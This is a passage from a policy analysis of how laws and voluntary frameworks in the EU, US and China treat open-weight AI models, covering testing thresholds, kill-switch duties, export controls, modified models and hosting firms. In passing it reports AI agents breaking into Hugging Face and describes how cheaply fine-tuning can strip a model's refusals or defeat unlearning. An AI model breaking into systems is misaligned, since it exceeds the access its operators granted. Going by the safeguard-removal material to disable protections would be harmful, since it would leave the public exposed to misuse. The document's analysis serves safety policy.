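Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model both score 110 without safeguards. A malicious customer of the closed model can get only 70 points' worth of help, because the service refuses most dangerous requests and closes suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads the open-weight model can get the full 110, and perhaps 115 after further training. A rule with a threshold of 100 would cover both models if it were based on ability without safeguards, but only the open-weight model if it were based on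 what users can obtain.

The second rule is worded neutrally but is much stricter on open-weight models in practice. It suits decisions about public release, but it would be a poor basis for duties about theft or internal use, because thieves and the company's own staff get the closed model without its safeguards.

### The case for a lower threshold

The main reason to test open-weight models at a lower level of capability is that mistakes last longer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Developers can withdraw a closed model, and Ramkumar reports that two versions of Anthropic's Mythos had been shut down before the August framework.

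An invented example shows how much releasing the weights could matter. Testing has a 2 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability, whether the model is open or closed. If it misses one, misuse causes one unit of harm a month. The closed developer notices after a month and cuts off access, while copies of the open-weight model stay dangerous for 24 months, until better defences make them harmless.

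| Model | Chance of a missed danger | Months of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Open-weight | 2% | 24 | 0.48 |

For the open-weight model to have the same expected harm, testing could miss a danger only about once in 1,200 cases, instead of once in 50. No current test is likely to be that reliable. A lower threshold compensates by covering models that seem safe on a quick measure but might not be.

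The example exaggerates in some ways. The developer of a closed model may take longer than a month to notice misuse, or never notice it, and thieves may steal the weights. Attackers may also abandon an old open-weight model for a better one. The calculation also leaves out the model's benefits over those 24 months, including its help to defenders. Open weights would still cause more harm unless these corrections were very large, but a fair comparison of harms and benefits might favour publication.

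How much lower the threshold should be depends partly on how models are tested. Suppose that further training by an expert raises a model's hacking score by 12 points, that the test is accurate to within 5 points, and that a score of 100 is dangerous. A regulator who tests models without further training should examine open-weight models that score 83 or more. If the testers have already trained the model as hard as an attacker could, as OpenAI attempted with gpt-oss, the score already includes the 12 points and the threshold need only be 95. Better testing would therefore let the regulator treat open and closed models more alike.

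A lower threshold would cover more models, including some from universities and small firms, which a delay would hurt most. The July letter warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas, and developers already there might ignore the threshold. The burden on universities and small firms is manageable if the government pays for the tests and limits how long they take. The overseas problem is more serious, because a rule that American developers obey and Chinese developers don't would leave the most capable open-weight models untested.

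The United States could adopt equal treatment or a lower threshold for its voluntary review without a new law. The June order does not contain the exemption described in reports of the framework, and it leaves the threshold to officials. Officials could invite developers to submit open-weight models before publication, and they can already test published ones without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But the order does not authorise the compulsory reviews Amodei wants, so those would probably need an act of Congress.

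## Safety duties that an open-weight developer can and cannot perform

Before publishing the weights, an open-weight developer can test its model, write a safety plan and admit auditors, just as a closed developer can. Afterwards, it can't see how people use downloaded copies, and it can't correct those copies or switch them off. So if a law classes a near-frontier open-weight model as frontier, most of the useful safety work has to happen before release.

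### The EU code of practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed list of duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the top class under the EU AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this in some other way.

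On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not on the list, though the Commission says new signatures can take time to appear. Only two of the six open-weight models compared earlier, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large 4, came from signatories.

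| Duty | Before publishing the weights | After publishing them |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | possible | possible, but too late to stop the release |
| Published safety plan | possible | useful mainly for later models |
| Model report | possible | the developer can update the report but not the copies |
| Protection of the weights | possible | pointless |
| Misuse monitoring | possible on the developer's own service | indirect signs only, apart from that service |
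| Incident reporting | possible | possible for incidents the developer hears about |
| Correction or withdrawal | possible | impossible for downloaded copies |
| Outside audit | possible | possible, but too late to stop the release |

### Testing, safety plans and model reports

Signatories must assess a model fully before they put it on the EU market. Their testers have to try at least as hard as the people likely to misuse the model. Samwald and colleagues name fine-tuning as one method and consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers who got access to Kimi K3 only at launch would have had too little time before the promised release of its weights 11 days later.

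Testers of a closed model can count the safeguards around it as some protection. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want developers to measure the most that a skilled attacker could get out of the weights. Prompting the model gives only a lower bound, so testers should also fine-tune it and edit its weights. They cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards grows with model size. A developer who tests only the guarded version is therefore likely to underestimate the danger of its largest models most.

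A safety plan for an open-weight model needs different contents from one for a closed model, but it is no harder to write. Under the code, the plan must normally define risk levels by capability and describe the safeguards required at each level. A closed developer can promise to suspend accounts if misuse increases, but an open-weight developer will have few options after release, so its plan should specify which test results would stop it from publishing the model.

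The model report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what could make them unacceptable. For an open-weight model, one such condition might be that somebody finds an easy way to restore an ability the developer had removed. Signatories must update the report if such a condition arises or after a serious incident, and usually every six months for their most capable models. After an update, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards for every user, but a developer that has published the weights can only warn people.

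### Protecting the weights

Even a developer that plans to publish its weights should protect them before release, because testing may show that it shouldn't release them. Signatories must guard against insiders and against outside groups as capable as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The duty lasts until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

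The code also exempts a model from the duty to protect its weights if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. The Biden administration's export rule had a similar exemption, but it compared training compute instead of capability. Under the code, each strong open-weight release can free some closed developers from this duty. This makes sense if the open-weight model is more capable at every dangerous task, since a thief could download it instead.

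However, the exemption doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. Read literally, it could cover Birch, the invented model that has mediocre general scores but can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Samwald and colleagues also say that signatories should interpret the code in light of its aim to reduce systemic risk, which would be a good reason to reject the literal reading.

### Monitoring misuse and reporting incidents

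Samwald and colleagues give 11 examples of how to monitor a model after release. An open-weight developer can use most of them, such as collecting feedback, paying people who report flaws, and searching forums and known malware for signs of the model. But the developer can't log what people type into copies they run on their own machines. It could therefore follow the wording of the duty to monitor and still miss an attacker who runs the model offline.

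Tse and colleagues suggest two indirect methods. Developers can look for patterns of abuse on comparable hosted services and examine modified versions that people post publicly. They can also embed hidden marks in the weights or output to help trace copies, although a determined user can remove them.

The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
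- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property

Each deadline runs from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. After an attack on a hospital, a closed developer can search its own records for the account responsible. An open-weight developer may hear of its model's role from the police months later, if at all, so it can meet the two-day deadline and still report too late to help. It will also usually lack the attacker's inputs, which signatories are supposed to include in their analysis of the cause if they know them.

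### Correction, withdrawal and audit

If a model's risks are unacceptable, signatories must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it "as necessary". An open-weight developer can delete its official files and publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. Tse and colleagues accept that if a published model later turns out to be too dangerous, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, such as the sites that host it.

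Samwald and colleagues don't prohibit open release for this reason, but they require signatories to leave a safety margin before release in case people get round the safeguards. The safeguards must also be robust enough for the way the signatory intends to distribute the model, against threats that include fine-tuning attacks. A signatory that applies this strictly can hardly count an open-weight model's refusals as a safeguard.

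Outside evaluators must normally test a model as well, unless the signatory has looked for qualified ones and failed to find any. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. Publishing the weights doesn't give outsiders that information. Open-weight developers could also give auditors access to their records, though Brundage and colleagues designed their scheme for closed models. To influence a release, the audit has to finish before the weights are published.

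Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. A closed model can change whenever its developer updates the weights or the software around them. A finding about a published weight file can last longer because the file does not change, but the finding may be weak evidence about the fine-tuned versions that people actually use.

### Comparison with models already on the market

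The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have either passed a full assessment or reached the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. It must not create a materially different way for harm to occur, must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and must have no other known feature that materially increases the risk. If it meets all three for a given risk, the signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk.

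A new open-weight model would probably fail this comparison even if its scores exactly matched those of a closed reference model, because anyone can strip its safeguards. Samwald and colleagues list both release strategy and the removal of guardrails as possible sources of systemic risk. A reference model with published weights would make the comparison fairer, but the signatory would still need enough information about that model to assess it fully, and the weights alone might not provide this.

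The rule also limits the ratchet described earlier, in which developers use each release to justify a slightly more dangerous one, because the new model must score no higher than one that was already acceptable. But signatories may disregard small capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. The code doesn't clearly prevent them from using a model that passed this way as the next reference, so small gains could still accumulate.

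### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 specifically for open-weight models near the frontier in risk-relevant domains. They started from an existing framework for frontier AI and changed the parts that assume the developer still controls the model. Four considerations determine how cautious a developer should be:

- Deployment environment means where and how people run the model. Once the weights are public, this could be anywhere, with or without supervision.
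- Threat source means who or what might cause harm. Malicious users range from people who copy a published trick to teams with a developer's resources. A skilled team can remove the safeguards once and share the result with everybody else.
- Enabling capability means what the model can do with no safeguards and after further training by an expert.
- Societal resilience means how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through good computer security or checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

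A release crosses the risk threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Because the first two are worse for open weights, Tse and colleagues want testing and precautions to begin at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones.

| Stage | What works for a closed model | What they recommend for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | track how customers use the model | allow for uses the developer can't see |
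| Setting thresholds | let safeguards absorb some of the risk | act at a lower level of capability |
| Analysing risks | test the system as customers will use it | test what an expert could extract from the weights |
| Evaluating the result | accept a medium risk if access is controlled | stage or restrict the release |
| Reducing risks | check customers and filter their requests | filter the training data and strengthen the model before release |
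| Governance | rely on the developer's own committees | also involve hosting sites and firms that adapt the model |

The evaluation stage sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can fully publish a green model if even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk. The developer should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one.

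The framework has no formula for combining the four considerations, so two developers could reach different decisions about the same model. It also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights become available in every country at once. A model that is tolerable where hospitals have good computer security may be dangerous elsewhere, and an attacker can choose the weakest target.

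Another weakness is that the amount of testing depends partly on how a model compares with the best closed ones. Models well below the closed frontier need only lighter measures, even though they could become just as dangerous a year or two later. Tse and colleagues don't specify how many months behind counts as "well below".

The framework is voluntary, and Z.ai, which helped write it, publishes open-weight models itself and so has a reason to keep the standards flexible. The framework is still stricter than the exemption the US government reportedly adopted in August, because its standards include testing near-frontier models before publishing them and suspending dangerous releases.

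### The AI Kill Switch Act

The hardest duty to apply to open weights is being able to switch a model off. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a federal bill that would impose this duty on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a covered company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the system down. In a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take such steps. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders.

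The bill has no provision about downloaded copies. Besides passing the $500 million revenue test described earlier, a covered company must run the system and offer it through a hosted service or similar means. The bill therefore doesn't cover a developer that only publishes weights for download. Kimi K3 would probably also fall below the bill's threshold of $100 million in computing costs, since its pre-training would have cost an estimated $7 million to $14 million at Heim and Koessler's low rental price.

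Lieu confirmed in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like once its weights are online. He left open the possibility of including open-weight models in an alert system later.

His account is less certain for a developer who publishes weights and also runs a large hosted service. For example, a company might spend $150 million on computing to train an open-weight model and earn $600 million a year from hosting it. The bill would cover this company and require it to be able to shut the model down. It could switch off its own service but not the copies on other people's machines. If the duty included those copies, the company could not comply, and a year of fines could cost it $730 million, more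 than it earns from the model. A court might well read the duty as covering only the company's own service, because much of the bill concerns users, accounts and access that a company controls.

The U.S. House text would also require the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and to consider how developers make weights available. Open-weight models could therefore come under the bill later, and the Secretary would then have to decide what counts as a kill switch for them.

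### Why the release decision carries so much weight

Giving open-weight and closed developers identical duties can amount to banning open weights. If a developer had to be able to shut down every copy of its model, no developer could legally release model weights. A legislature might have good reasons to stop the release of very dangerous models, but it should do so openly, after considering what users and defenders would lose, and not by accident through a rule written for hosted services.

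Limiting duties to what a developer can do avoids such a ban but gives developers an incentive to make their models harder to control. A company that publishes its weights no longer has to protect them, and it can't be expected to monitor most uses or cut off attackers, so it could escape some of its most expensive continuing duties.

A law can reduce this problem by requiring more of developers before publication, which adds to the case for a lower testing threshold for open-weight models. For the same reason, a developer should have to complete its tests, report and outside evaluation early enough for a bad result to change the decision to publish, and should wait if the results are inconclusive.

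### Staged release and delay

A developer can release a model in stages, for example by first admitting vetted testers, then offering a hosted service, and publishing the weights last. *Beyond the Binary* proposes several levels of openness, with access depending on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. The code lists withholding the weights at first as an example of a safety measure, and the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* also recommends staged release where appropriate.

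Staged release dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, commits to safety testing, staged releases and support for defenders in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. These examples show that developers find staged release workable but provide little evidence that it prevents harm.

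GLM-5.3 is a more recent test of staged release. By Z.ai's account, which Tse and colleagues cite, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The Firefox attacks described earlier show that the model still had a harmful ability after this process. This doesn't prove that the staging failed, because the partners may have found and fixed other problems. Nobody has published a comparison with what would have happened without the staging.

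A hosted stage can also give false reassurance, because it shows how people use the model only while the developer's safeguards are in place. An attacker may wait for the weights and then remove those safeguards, so developers still need to test an altered version of the model before they release the weights.

Delaying publication helps if defenders use the time. In the earlier example, the slower defenders finished their repairs three months after an open-weight model was published, so they would have finished in time if its developer had waited three months. But the delay would have achieved little if a rival had published an equally capable model during those months.

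### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the most durable defences available. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers tried to make safe after training. Filtering didn't reduce their performance on unrelated tasks.

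The alternatives are much weaker. Fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. "Unlearning" methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model but often only hide it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers defeated leading methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Other researchers have tried to confine dangerous abilities to a part of the model that the developer can leave out of the release, though so far only at small scale.

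Filtering training data has limits too. Alder, the invented model whose developer removed virology and hacking material, lacks the knowledge to make a pathogen, but a user could give it a virology manual and ask for help, so its testers should try this before release. Researchers also don't know exactly which training texts produce which abilities. Filtering is likely to be harder for hacking than for biological weapons, because finding and exploiting software flaws depends on skills that ordinary programmers need.

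Capability tests come too late to affect the choice of training data, so a legislature that wanted to require developers to filter that data would need an earlier trigger, such as planned training compute or the developer's research spending. Either trigger could miss an efficient open-weight developer.

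## Foreign developers, modified models and hosting companies

Even when a law classifies a model as frontier, there may be nobody to hold responsible for it. The developer may have no office in the country, a second firm may have altered the weights, and a third may run the modified model for customers. EU law formally covers foreign developers but excludes nearly everyone who modifies a model. California's law is unlikely to cover either group at present, and neither law imposes many obligations on hosting companies.

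### Developers with no local office

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere. The European Commission's guidelines count posting a model in a public repository as placing it on the market, so Moonshot can fall under the Act without selling anything in Europe.

Article 54 of the Act requires a developer outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before releasing a model there. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. It must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. Developers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the models pose systemic risk. Moonshot would therefore need one for Kimi K3 if training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, as it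 probably did.

A representative gives officials a point of contact but can't test or change the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. According to EUbusiness, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's R1 is one of the models given this extra time. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, and a withdrawal order can't remove copies that have already been downloaded.

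California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained and doesn't mention where the developer is based. But an American state can generally sue an outside company in its own courts only if the company has some deliberate connection with the state. Selling hosted access to Californians would probably be enough, while posting a file that Californians happen to download is a much weaker connection. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. That would cover a downloaded copy running on a server in Buffalo, but a court would still need authority over the developer.

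For Chinese models, the question is still mostly theoretical. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model had an estimated training compute of 10^26 FLOP or more. The largest were at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The state laws would therefore not cover these models even if their developers were based in California.

### What China asks of its own developers

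China's existing release rules apply to services. Hogue-Spears (2026) explains in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that before a company offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, it must pass a government security assessment and register its algorithm. By April 2025, 346 services had registered. Research and internal tools are exempt, so a company that only published weights would apparently not need this approval. However, most leading developers also run chatbots in China and need approval for those. The assessment concentrates on the content a service produces. Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to add tests of hacking ability and autonomy, which it could do without a new law.

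In July 2026 President Xi told a Shanghai conference to "encourage open-source", The Wire China reports, while China's commerce ministry was meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests:

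- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters, meaning weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of performance, usage, safety or efficiency

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would meet the second test but fall far short of the first. ChinaTalk counts only three other Chinese models that meet the second test, but DeepSeek and Z.ai may exceed two trillion weights with their next releases. The third test is the least predictable, because the draft names no ranking body and a high position in one narrow ranking might be enough.

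The rules for a covered model depend on how it leaves China. The table combines the ministry's published answers with the summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Route abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| App, website or programming interface run by the Chinese company | outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | outside the controls |
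| The company's own cloud servers abroad | an export, but may get an automatic licence |
| Weights supplied to a foreign customer | an export that needs a licence |
| New open-weight release | an export, but may get an automatic licence |
| Weights already public | outside the controls |

The draft therefore doesn't ban open weights. The ministry says automatic licences would mean near-immediate approval. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases. But under the draft, the ministry would know about each large release in advance and could stop approving them automatically. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the release of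 open models but isn't doing so now.

A separate item would ban the export of AI tools that write malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, so developers would have no quick way to publish a new model that officials classed as such a tool. The same model would be exempt if its weights were already public. This gives developers a reason to publish before the rule becomes final, and ChinaTalk notes the same incentive for models above two trillion parameters. Consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed.

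Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The timing suggests that the draft influenced them, but they had other reasons too. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and Alibaba can charge more easily for a model that nobody else can host.

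### Firms that alter a released model

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this should happen only in exceptional circumstances. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third threshold is an indicative test of this, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

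If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a fixed figure instead. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this figure as a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The rule applies only to outside firms. Further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

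Kimi K3 makes a useful example. Assume that Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier would become a provider above this amount:

(1.9 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At Heim and Koessler's low rental price, that much computing would cost more than $4 million. The standard formula gives the compute that three possible modifications would need.

| Alteration | Training tokens | Compute, FLOP | Share of original compute | New provider? |
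|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the model's refusals | 10 million | 6 × 10^18 | 0.00003% | no |
| Teach it specialised laboratory methods | 1 billion | 6 × 10^20 | 0.003% | no |
| Retrain it broadly | 12 trillion | 7.5 × 10^24 | 40% | yes |

The token counts are invented, but the first is higher than necessary, since researchers have undone safety training with far fewer examples. The first alteration would use about one-millionth of the compute that triggers the rule, or roughly $4 worth at the same price, though hiring a server large enough to hold the model would cost more. The altered model could help with almost any attack within its capabilities. The third alteration might only improve the model's Portuguese, but it would make the modifier a provider.

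Compute is a poor measure here because the modifier starts with a finished model. Fine-tuning may only have to expose an ability that the developer hid, which takes less compute than building that ability in pre-training. Several firms could also modify a model in turn, each using 20 per cent of the original training compute. If each counts only its own work, none becomes a provider, even though their combined compute is well over the one-third threshold.

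A new provider that has modified an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must meet all the duties for that class and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A small firm would find that very expensive, which helps to explain why the Commission set the threshold so high.

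No regulator could examine every altered model. The Manhattan Institute reports 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone. A rule could instead cover only those who publish a version of a systemic-risk model after deliberately removing its safeguards or training it in a listed dangerous field, however much compute they used. It would still miss people who keep their altered copies private.

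SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person concerned has used or intends to use, so a firm that fine-tunes Kimi K3 doesn't inherit Moonshot's 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm would have to use more than 10^26 FLOP itself, which would cost about $70 million at the same low price. This is true even though SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning when deciding whether a model passes 10^26 FLOP, which makes it seem stricter than the EU rule.

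This wording could leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and another company adds 2 × 10^25. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, so it counts as a frontier model. But the first company trained a model below the threshold and the second used too little compute of its own, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer. A court might read the law more broadly to avoid that result. On either reading, SB 53's compute count is aimed at large developers that build on their own or others' earlier models, and a small firm that modifies a model with little compute would not cross the threshold.

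### Companies that host open-weight models

A host runs somebody else's weights on its own servers and sells access to them. Amazon's cloud service offers Z.ai's models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks are also hosts. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all AI users, but they show that many people reach open-weight models through a company that could supervise them.

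Hosting companies can do most of what the developer can't do after publication. They can identify customers, record and filter requests, and close accounts, but the law seldom requires them to. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository remains the model's provider, and the repository doesn't become one.

American proposals to regulate cloud companies have mostly concerned training. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The rule never took effect. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to run similar checks on customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

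Such rules would reveal a new developer but not somebody misusing a finished model. A rented server that is large enough to run Kimi K3 and performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second would need about 160 years to reach 10^26 operations. A customer could therefore use it to run attacks for months without coming close to a training threshold.

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to finished models. It might cover a large cloud company that hosted weights another company had trained, but probably not if the model was as cheap to train as Kimi K3. Tse and colleagues' voluntary framework would involve hosts more widely.

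Hosting companies are better suited to monitoring how models are used than to testing what they can do. A host may offer hundreds of models and know no more about their training than anyone else who downloads them, but only the host can see what its customers ask. A law could limit the monitoring duty to large hosts and to models that a government tester has already found dangerous. That would exempt small hosts and treat Chinese and American models alike.

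Filters also block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff for help analysing the attack. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, the Manhattan Institute reports. A security team without such servers would need a host that could verify its purpose and relax the filters. Attackers could avoid the monitoring by using their own hardware or a host in a country without the rule.

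### Export controls after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after their weights are published, but "only at the right chokepoints". He begins with a case involving closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Hogue-Spears, the controls lasted 18 days.

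The order worked because every user depended on one company's servers. No single company controls access to a file that thousands of people hold and can post again. Just Security similarly argues that export controls on open models would be porous, and suggests choosing how to release each model according to its risk.

If Khawam is right, governments should look for whatever remains scarce after a model's weights are released. Candidates include advanced chips, rented computing power and access to the closed models from which rivals distil. Controls on these mainly slow down the next model. Controls on hosting affect the models that people already have, because a government can order a cloud company to stop serving one. All of these controls can be evaded. The White House's claim that Moonshot used restricted NVIDIA servers in Thailand, if true, shows how chips can reach a developer through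 a third country.

A government could also act just before publication, while the developer still holds the only copies. China's draft would do this. An American licence for publishing weights would face a constitutional challenge, since it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, however courts decide that question.

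### Effects on where and whether developers release models

A developer can avoid EU duties by clearly excluding the Union from its licence. Meta withheld some of its multimodal models from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation there. But a firm that builds an excluded model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The duties then pass to a company that didn't train the model and may know little about its data. Many firms would avoid excluded models, leaving Europeans with fewer to choose from, but the licence wouldn't stop attackers from using them.

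Moving the training abroad achieves less. Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 depends on where the data centre is, so a company that wants European or Californian customers gains little by moving it. China's draft also makes it harder for a company to leave, by requiring firms to register transfers of listed technology to foreign owners. ChinaTalk connects this requirement to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta, a sale that Beijing then reversed. A developer has most to gain from moving if it publishes weights free of charge and has no customers or property where the rules apply.

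Each threshold also affects design. A Chinese developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, or offer a larger model only through its own service, which the draft doesn't cover. Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights is consistent with the second choice. American controls can also push customers towards open models. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic and promised borderless access. The order gave Z.ai a strong selling point, though it can't have prompted the company to build the model, which must have been nearly finished by then.

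The hardest problem for a single country is that its rules can slow its own open-weight developers while foreign models remain available to download. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models made up 36.5 per cent. This gap would probably grow if American developers had to wait for tests and Chinese developers didn't. The exemption that the White House reportedly adopted avoids this disadvantage by leaving both countries' models untested.

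Banning the foreign models would create other problems. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a version that an American start-up had improved. It also cites a letter in which the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies warned that losing access to the models would raise their costs while foreign competitors could still use them. In a survey the letter cites, nearly half the founders used open-weight models in their products.

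A duty on large hosts would avoid part of this trade-off because it would depend on where the customers are. American hosts would have to monitor a risky model's use whether it came from Moonshot or OpenAI. The rule wouldn't cover companies that run the weights themselves, so it couldn't replace testing before release.

### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American laboratories antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled open releases of risk-tested models. This would give the laboratories a reason to publish more. They want the protection because antitrust law makes competitors wary of working together against theft and distillation. A schedule would also let developers plan around American releases, which are now occasional and voluntary.

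The institute concedes that the models must also pose no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. It is hard for a model to meet that condition and still be good enough to compete with Chinese ones. Laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, and a rival with the published weights could generate as many training examples as it liked undetected. A model weak enough to remove that worry might attract few users.

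A promised release date could also put pressure on the testers. If a model failed shortly before its deadline, the laboratory might have to publish a weaker one or lose its legal protection. The law would need to allow delays without penalty when a risk test went badly, but a laboratory that didn't want to publish could then use doubtful results as an excuse. Congress would also have to define security cooperation narrowly, so that the companies couldn't use it to coordinate prices or release dates. The bargain wouldn't cover foreign developers or American ones that didn't want the protection.

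Hedlin suggests paying for open models instead. The government would set performance and safety criteria in advance and pay developers that met them. He estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars. The government would also favour secure American open-weight models in its purchasing, and closed laboratories could sell smaller developers the right to distil their models. Payment on delivery is better for safety than a release schedule, because a developer whose model fails the tests is not paid, but no deadline forces it to publish. The payments would cost taxpayers far more than an antitrust exemption, and a developer that didn't need the money could still publish an untested model.
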